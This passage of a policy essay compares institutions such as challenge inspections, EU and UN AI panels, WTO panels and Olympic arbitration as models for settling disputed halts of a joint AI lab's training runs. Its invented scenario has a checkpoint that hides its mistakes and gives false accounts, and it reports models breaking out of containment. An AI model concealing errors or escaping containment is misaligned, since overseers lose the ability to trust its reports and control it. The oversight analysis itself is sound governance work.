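A state that doesn't want to wait can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The other state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border. It must let them in, though it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

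The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, and abstaining has the same effect as voting to let it go ahead.

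The MIRI draft also has challenge inspections, and its notes cite the convention as the model. But it reverses the convention's most important rule by requiring the Council's consensus for an inspection, so the United States could block an inspection of an American site. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must also approve the inspectors. To speed this up, the technical body would keep lists of approved people, in effect a roster.

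No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention. That may be because the threat of inspection discouraged cheating, or because governments feared a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Either way, nobody has tested the 12-hour vote in a real dispute. The vote is weaker evidence than the Olympic arbitrators' record, because we don't know whether a government accused of hiding weapons would let inspectors in.

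### Who gains when nobody decides

The two treaties have different defaults, meaning what happens if the decision-makers fail to act. The default determines who gains from delay.

| Procedure | What happens without a decision | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Convention's challenge inspection | Inspectors go in | The state that requested it |
| MIRI draft's challenge inspection | Inspectors stay out | The state under suspicion |
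| MIRI draft's pause on a training run | The run stays paused | Those who want it stopped |
| MIRI draft's emergency change to the limits | The change lapses after 30 days | Those who oppose the change |

At a joint lab, delay would benefit the halting state if a halt continued by default, and the other states if it lapsed by default. A deadline helps only if the rules also specify what happens when it passes.

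The convention's voting rule would be hard to copy in a small group. In a group of five, a three-quarters majority is four votes. If the halting state couldn't vote, the other four would all have to agree that its halt was frivolous. If one state formally disputing the halt couldn't vote either, only three voters would remain, too few to ever block the halt. The convention avoids this problem because 39 members can still vote if both sides of a dispute sit on the Council.

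A joint lab could more easily copy the convention's separation of access from judgement. Under the convention, letting inspectors in doesn't imply that the inspected state is guilty. Reviewers at a joint lab could similarly get the logs and checkpoints as soon as a state disputed a halt, before anyone decided whether the halt was justified. Neither side could then delay the review by arguing about access.

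The convention also discourages frivolous requests. After an inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should bear any of the cost. A joint lab that adopted this penalty should apply it only to bad faith and not to honest mistakes, because a state facing a bill of 100 million dollars for a two-week halt might keep quiet about a real danger.

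### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union already has a standing panel of AI experts. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants to replace any member it dismisses. A similar list might have helped the WTO fill its appeals tribunal, which has no members.

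At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each country should have between one and three members, if it has suitable applicants. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that every small country could supply an expert in advanced AI and wanted the Commission to put expertise first. A joint lab would have the same difficulty finding experts if each member state insisted on a seat.

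The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members, assigns their tasks and provides its secretariat. For each task, the Commission may choose a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors, so the panel often works like a roster. These experts are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation does not provide for paying them for work they start themselves, including issuing a "qualified alert", the panel's most important power.

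### Qualified alerts

The panel can issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.

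The AI Office can ask the panel for more information at any point before deciding on an alert. The alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers, and the two-week limit starts only when the Office receives a complete alert, so the Office can postpone its own deadline. A joint lab's panel should not have this power, because the losing side would suspect it of stalling.

The panel also can't demand documents from a company directly. A third of its members must first authorise a rapporteur's request, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can ask the company, and only the rapporteur and contributors may see the answer. If the panel needed documents before issuing an alert, the two official stages alone could take four weeks, not counting the time the company takes to reply. Four weeks with every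 chip idle would cost a joint lab about 202 million dollars.

The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model, which involves them more closely with it. The regulation requires the Commission to check whether the appointment would compromise a task the expert already has. If so, another member takes over that task. This could prevent some of the trouble that arose in the WTO's hormones case, where scientists judged criticism of their own assessments.

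No alert had been publicly reported by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's recent work without mentioning one. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed afterwards.

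That special meeting took place 88 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, although the panel had been in place before the attack began. The panel wasn't solely responsible for the delay. The AI Office got its enforcement powers over these companies only on 2 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and it sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Appointing experts in advance evidently doesn't guarantee a quick response, because someone also has to bring them the problem and have the power to act on their advice.

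Appointing the experts took a long time too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August until its own full powers began a year later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications closed on 14 September 2025 and the appointments came eight and a half months later, so the panel existed for only the last two months of the year it was supposed to cover. A joint lab should fill its panel before training starts.

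The panel may have no role in a dispute over an unfinished model if the run was halted before the model got out. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

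### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appoints them from the Secretary-General's nominees, so no single state controls the choice.

Its main task is to summarise existing research on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report, without telling governments what to do. It does not need privileged access to a company's models for this work and has no power to demand such access. It resembles the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel more than a dispute board. The table compares the two official panels with the technical body in the MIRI draft.

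| | EU panel | UN panel | MIRI draft's technical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | European Commission | UN General Assembly | Executive Council appoints the head |
| Access to models | Through the Commission | No special access | Checkpoints on request |
| Time limit | AI Office has two weeks to handle an alert | Yearly report | None for disputes |
| Power over training | None | None | Can pause a run, subject to veto |

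Neither official panel can settle a disputed halt. The panels' members could be good candidates for a joint lab's roster, because they have already passed some checks on expertise and conflicts of interest. They would still need security clearance, and a few might have to step aside because they had already advised on the same model.

### The scientists' proposed standards body

In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing such models and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

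Press accounts of the proposed body don't mention a power to rule on disputes, but the body could make ruling easier. If a halting state claimed that a lab's containment was inadequate, reviewers could compare the containment with a standard written before the dispute. They might find a breach within days, while measuring a model's hidden tendencies could take much longer. A register of incidents would also help reviewers estimate how often a given failure leads to harm.

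Scientists would still disagree about what the incidents meant. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect poor engineering. The letter partly supports this view, describing some of them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A panel could accept both views and still uphold a halt, since a dangerous run needs stopping whether the fault lies in the model or in the sandbox. The cause would matter more when the panel decided what the lab had to fix before restarting.

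Reviewers can lose access to the evidence even if everyone trusts them. CNA reported that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. A joint lab's host state could block a panel in the same way unless its own law gave the panel a right of access.

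## One disputed halt under three designs

None of these bodies has ruled on a halted training run, but each has done part of the job. The table compares them.

| Body | When members take up their posts | Time to a ruling | Independence safeguards | Access to evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide committee | Before any request | 11 weeks to a first recommendation, about 8 months to a final one | Yearly disclosures, recusal | Mostly what the applicant state supplies | Advisory |
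| WTO hormones panel | After the dispute began | 28 months from adopting the expert procedure to the report | Parties may object to experts | Parties' submissions; inferences if a state refuses | Binding once adopted, subject to appeal |
| FIDIC standing board | At the start of the project | 84-day limit | Both sides choose members, or an outside official does | Site visits, progress reports | Binding unless overturned |
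| British adjudicator | After the dispute began | About 35 days from notice | A nominating body chooses if the parties disagree | What the parties submit | Binding unless overturned |
| Vaccine-trial boards, 2020 | Before the first volunteer | 6 to 47 days from pause to restart, including regulators | Outside experts; sponsor cannot see the results | Direct access to unblinded data | Advisory |
| Olympic arbitrators | Roster before each Games | 1 to 4 days to a hearing or decision | Division's president picks; parties may challenge | One hearing; power to order documents | Binding at once |
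| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | After the incident | About a week to first findings, 28 days to a public report | METR unpaid; OpenAI could redact | Data that OpenAI selected | None |
| EU scientific panel | Before any alert | No alert reported | No work for AI providers | Requests through the AI Office | Advisory |

The Olympic arbitrators, Britain's vaccine reviewers and the team at OpenAI were the quickest. Each had a limited question to answer, and others had already collected much of the evidence.

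The arbitrators in the Valieva case also had a fixed deadline. She was due to skate on 15 February, and the IOC appealed to ensure a ruling in time, according to the International Testing Agency (2022), which handles anti-doping work for sports bodies. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS, 2022) announced that the first application arrived at 20:45 on 11 February. CAS reported that the hearing opened just under 48 hours later and lasted five hours and 36 minutes. A halted run has no such deadline, so the lab's founding agreement would have to set one.

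A deadline can work even for a reviewer with no prior knowledge of the dispute. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) reports a survey in which 48% of respondents said British adjudications typically took 29 to 42 days from referral, and another 16% said 28. About a third reported longer cases, which require both parties' consent. Respondents blamed complexity for delays far more often than they blamed the parties' behaviour.

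The slower bodies, several of which were standing bodies, tried to settle the whole question, took evidence in rounds and waited for scheduled meetings. The methyl bromide committee takes months despite its decades of experience. A British adjudicator is appointed after the dispute begins, yet takes less than half as long as a FIDIC standing board may take.

### An invented halt

In this invented dispute, five states, A to E, own a joint lab. During a training run, testers give a checkpoint 200 tasks in which it must report its own mistakes. In 12 of them it hides a mistake and gives a false account when asked. State A orders a halt. B and C call this a pretext because a company in A is about to release a competing model. D and E are undecided.

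The halt stays in force until an interim ruling. It idles 100,000 chips, which costs 7.2 million dollars a day under the earlier assumption. The table shows the dispute's timeline, in days, under each of the three designs.

| Stage | Ad hoc panel | Standing panel | Cleared roster | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form the panel, settle recusals | 30 | 1 | 2 | WTO limit for choosing panelists; Paris Olympic case; roster assumed a day slower |
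| Get access and evidence | 16 | 1 | 3 | OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood; other two assumed |
| Examine the claim | 7 | 7 | 7 | First findings at OpenAI |
| Hear the parties and decide | 1 | 1 | 1 | Valieva hearing and decision |
| Total days | 54 | 10 | 13 | |
| Idle cost, millions of dollars | 388.8 | 72.0 | 93.6 | |

With an ad hoc panel, A gains from delay and objects to one candidate after another. After 20 days, an outside official takes over and appoints three reviewers within ten more days. The reviewers then need security clearances and terms for examining the model, which take another 16 days.

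The standing panel's members declare their conflicts of interest on the first day, and one who used to work for A's company steps aside. Because the panel has been receiving the lab's logs every week, it needs only the latest logs, the checkpoint, and A's test records.

With a roster, an official from outside the five states draws three names on the first day, and the states have until the end of the second day to object. The reviewers already hold clearances and a right to enter the lab, but they still need a few days to learn its systems.

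Under every design, the reviewers must also establish that the checkpoint they receive is the one A tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways for states to check claims about one another's models and finds that methods built into chips, or attached to them, need substantial further research before they would be hard to evade. Interviews with staff need no new technology, but a determined liar may go undetected. The lab could compute a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint when saving it and send the fingerprint to the panel. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint.

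Suppose the reviewers run 200 new tasks of the same kind and find concealment in nine. A's claim about the model would then be broadly correct. B and C may still be right about A's motive, since a state can have a commercial reason to stop a dangerous run. The panel could spend weeks on that motive without learning whether training should continue, so it should leave the question of motive for the full ruling.

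The ad hoc total depends heavily on its first two rows. If the parties took 119 days to choose reviewers, as long as the WTO took to choose its hormones experts, the total would be 143 days and the idle cost just over a billion dollars. If a nominating body appointed reviewers within five days, as in Britain, and they got access in three, the total would be 16 days and the idle cost 115.2 million dollars. But three days is optimistic for clearing people nobody had vetted.

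The standing panel is only three days faster than the roster, which saves 21.6 million dollars. Suppose the standing panel costs 5 million dollars a year, as estimated earlier, and the roster costs 1 million, for 20 retainers of 50,000 dollars each. The standing panel is then cheaper overall if a contested halt occurs at least once every 5.4 years. If the lab can find other work for nine-tenths of its chips, the three days are worth only 2.2 million dollars, and there must be nearly two contested halts a year to justify the standing panel's extra cost. The roster's advantage over the ad hoc panel is much more robust. Even with nine-tenths of the chips busy, the roster saves about 30 million dollars in a single dispute, enough to pay the retainers for 30 years.

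### When another day of review is worth its cost

After seven days of examination, the panel might ask for an eighth. The extra day is worth taking if the expected harm avoided by a better decision exceeds one day's idle cost:

fall in the chance of a wrong restart × harm from a wrong restart > idle cost per day

The day must cut the chance of a wrong restart by more than 0.72 percentage points if that restart would do $1 billion of harm. If it would do $10 billion of harm, the cut must be more than 0.072 points.

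The panel will usually learn less each day than it did the day before. Suppose a panel ruling after one day would have an 8% chance of wrongly restarting a dangerous run. The table shows the last day of deliberation worth taking if each further day halves that chance, and if each cuts it by only a tenth.

| Harm from a wrong restart | Cut needed to justify a day | Last day worth taking, chance halves daily | Last day worth taking, chance falls by a tenth daily |
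|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7.2 points | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| $1 billion | 0.72 points | Day 4 | Day 2 |
| $10 billion | 0.072 points | Day 7 | Day 24 |
| $100 billion | 0.0072 points | Day 11 | Day 46 |

A hundredfold disagreement about the harm, from 1 billion dollars to 100 billion, changes the length of the review by a week when reviewers learn fast and by more than six weeks when they learn slowly. Good access and ready-made tests help reviewers learn faster, so they shorten the review and make the disagreement about harm less important.

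The rule should also count the value of not wrongly prolonging a halt. If a mistaken interim ruling kept the chips idle for 50 more days, it would waste 360 million dollars, so cutting the chance of that mistake by one percentage point is worth 3.6 million dollars. The rule must also allow for evidence arriving in batches. If a test takes three days, the panel should compare what it expects to learn from the whole test with the cost of three idle days, even if the first two days would teach it nothing.

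The parties will fight over the harm figure because it largely determines the answer and nobody can measure it. Insurers can estimate fire losses from long records of past fires, but no such record exists for accidents with these models. A can describe a model that escapes and attacks hospitals, while B and C can describe a few embarrassing errors that engineers catch in testing. They may also count different victims. A state with poorly defended power stations has more to lose than one whose stations are well defended, and people outside all five states have no vote at the lab.

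A panel could avoid choosing a single figure for the harm by reporting the level at which its answer would change. If it expects another day to cut the chance of a wrong restart by a quarter of a percentage point, the extra day is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed 2.88 billion dollars. Members can argue about whether a hidden-mistakes problem could do that much damage, which is easier than agreeing on an exact sum. Before the run, they could also agree on a range of harm for each kind of failure.

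### Capture, stale knowledge and stalled selection

Critics can reasonably worry that standing panels will be captured. Everyone knows who the members are, so states and companies have years to befriend them, and members who like their posts will want reappointment. WTO rules contain several defences against this. Appellate Body members hear cases in rotation, which makes it harder for a state to court the three who will hear its case. Nobody may contact a panel privately about its case, and individual panelists' opinions are anonymous. Anonymity would be especially useful to an AI expert who might later want a job in a state that lost.

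Rotation helps only if the panel has more members than it needs for one case. If each case needs three members and the panel has only three, everyone sits every time. A joint lab would need perhaps nine panel members to make the draw hard to predict, and at that size a standing panel starts to look like a roster.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration Rules applicable to the CAS ad hoc division*, which govern disputes at the Olympics, also bar CAS arbitrators from acting as counsel before the division. A similar rule would suit AI reviewers. A joint lab could forbid panelists to advise any member state on a halt, or to test models for the lab while they serve.

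Expertise can also become outdated, since a researcher who leaves a laboratory for a four-year panel post may soon know old models better than new ones. Rules published by the Ozone Secretariat require the Montreal Protocol's experts to publish a table of the expertise they have and lack, and to update it at least once a year. If a nomination raises a question outside the methyl bromide committee's knowledge, the committee can get written advice from a consulting expert. The parties require the committee to state clearly what role the expert played, under procedures also on the Secretariat's website. A panel on halts could use outside specialists in the same way without making them judges.

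Disuse is also a risk. The WTO's Permanent Group of Experts had no cases in its first 13 years, and a panel with nothing to do loses practice. Automatic referral and smaller tasks between disputes would help. Construction boards often try to settle arguments early, although their users disagree about how often. Half of the individuals, many of whom were rating their own work, but only 32% of the companies said boards take such steps "very often or always", according to King's College London's *Centre of Construction Law and Dispute Resolution publishes 2024 International Dispute Board*.

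Ad hoc panels avoid most of these problems, and members pay for them only when a dispute arises. But the reviewers start without access, and the side that gains from delay can slow their selection.

Organisations that fund construction projects seem to dislike that delay. The law firm Palmers reports that 75% of funders in the King's College survey preferred standing boards because they save time. Only five funders took part, so this probably means three out of four. According to a foreword to the survey by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, parties frequently appoint ad hoc boards only at the end of a project. If a panel is hard to set up, people save up their complaints. At a joint lab, a state might ignore several small warnings because none seemed worth a month of argument over reviewers, and then halt the run over the last one.

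Stalling is a more immediate danger than capture because it can begin with the first dispute. Capture takes time, and the lab can reduce the risk with short terms, rotation and a larger pool of experts.

### Who is left to serve

All three designs need people who can examine a frontier model and are acceptable to the parties. Few outsiders have had the access they would need to learn how to examine one. METR and Redwood carried out both summer reviews at OpenAI, and METR was also one of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November. Most people who work on such models every day are employed by a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, and may own shares in them.

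A bar on nationals would shrink the group further. WTO rules keep citizens of the disputing states off a panel unless the parties agree otherwise. The bar also covers citizens of third parties, which are other members that have joined the case because they have a substantial interest in it. If a customs union is a party, citizens of all its member countries are excluded, according to the WTO. For a joint lab owned by the United States, Britain and the European Union, this rule would exclude citizens of 29 countries, including the home countries of most outside organisations that examined frontier models in 2026.

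Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people in the world could judge A's claim from the raw evidence. The table shows how much exclusions reduce that number under three nationality rules.

| Step | No bar | Bar on A, B and C | Bar on all five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to judge the claim | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| No job or shares at a frontier developer (40%) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Not a citizen of a barred state | 120 | 66 | 30 |
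| Available at once and cleared (one in three) | 40 | 22 | 10 |
| Has not already judged this model (half) | 20 | 11 | 5 |

The middle column assumes that 45% of the remaining experts are citizens of A, B or C, and the last column assumes that 75% are citizens of one of the five. With only five people left, each side could object to one, leaving three, and the panel would stop if any of them fell ill. The percentages are guesses, but each exclusion removes a share of the people still left, whatever the starting number. In the hormones case, 71 names yielded six experts.

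A long roster can also contain fewer independent experts than its length suggests. British nominating bodies had 791 adjudicators registered in April 2024, but Nazzini and Godhe warn that the actual number is lower because many people register with several bodies. A joint lab that combined the names on the EU panel, the UN panel and the evaluators' staff lists might count the same person twice. People on the combined list may also share former employers, in which case replacing one with another would not make the panel more independent.

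The lab could make better use of a small pool of experts by separating judges from witnesses. The three judges would need enough technical knowledge to follow the evidence, but they wouldn't have to be leading researchers on deception. Experts with ties to a company or a member state could still explain the tests and answer questions from the judges and both sides. TEAP's rules similarly let a member whom the panel has excluded from a subject answer questions about it if asked and, in some cases, join the discussion without a vote.

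This would allow a limited nationality rule. Citizens of A, B and C could testify in the dispute but not judge it. D and E also have an interest because they own part of the lab, but their citizens could sit on the panel if they disclosed their interests. Excluding everyone with any interest may leave a panel that can't understand the model and depends on the lab's own staff to explain the evidence.

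### An interim ruling in days, a full ruling later

The interim panel in the example can ask whether its own tests reproduce the behaviour A reported, and whether any restricted form of training would be safe enough for the next few weeks, without deciding whether the model is deceptive in general. After seeing nine concealments in 200 tasks, it might keep the run stopped but let the lab use half the chips for experiments and further tests. If the full ruling came on day 60, the 50 extra days would then cost 180 million dollars instead of 360 million.

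In Olympic arbitration, the arbitrators can make sure the second stage happens by setting a deadline for the claimant to take the case to the regular procedure, or by sending it there themselves. The president of the CAS division also reads each decision before the panel signs it and may point out problems of substance, but can't overrule the arbitrators. A similar check on an AI panel's decision could take an hour and catch a misread chart.

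The same people could make both rulings, as in Olympic arbitration. The WTO also sends disputes about compliance back to the original panel where possible. If its roster is big enough, the joint lab could instead keep one of the three panelists for the full ruling and draw two new ones, to balance familiarity with a fresh view.

A serious objection to this design is that the first ruling may decide the outcome. Suppose the run had 45 days left when A halted it. If a standing panel allowed a restart on day 10, training would finish on day 55, before the full ruling. The model would exist, and members would have plans for it. If the panel upheld the halt, the lab might reassign its engineers and fall behind its rivals, and by day 60 perhaps nobody would want to resume the run.

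British adjudication supports the objection up to a point, because a ruling that is provisional in law often ends the dispute. According to Nazzini and Godhe, 52% of respondents said that none of their adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration in the past year, and another 18% put the figure below 5%. Many losing parties may have thought the decision fair. Others may have found further proceedings too expensive, or needed to move on to the next project.

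A hasty first ruling can also change the rules for later disputes. The CAS panel in the Valieva case said its reasons rested on "very limited facts". Yet WADA (2022) complained that the decision had in effect rewritten its code for every young athlete. A joint lab could reduce this danger by not treating interim rulings as precedents.

A narrow first stage will influence which claims states bring. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, 63% of respondents named "smash-and-grab" claims among the most common. In these, a contractor demands payment because the other side failed to send a valid notice in time, whatever the work was worth. A halting state might similarly base its halt on a missing log file, because a panel can confirm that in an hour. The panel should therefore have to find that the fault could lead to the alleged harm, not merely that someone broke a rule.

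English courts allow the payer to argue later about what the work was worth, but only after paying the sum due under the first decision. A joint lab could similarly bar a state that ignored an interim ruling from requesting the full one until it complied. This works only if the parties can't keep reopening the interim stage. In a 2023 judgment quoted in King's College London's *2023 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Lord Justice Coulson said that it is harder to "pay now, argue later" when the parties are "constantly arguing now". The lab could limit each halt to one interim ruling unless new evidence about the model appears.

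Even with these rules, the interim ruling would probably do more than the full ruling to decide the outcome, and members should choose its panel on that assumption. The alternative is to leave the run stopped until the full ruling, which would cost 432 million dollars in the example if every chip sat idle for 60 days. That would also, in practice, settle the dispute in favour of whichever state called the halt.
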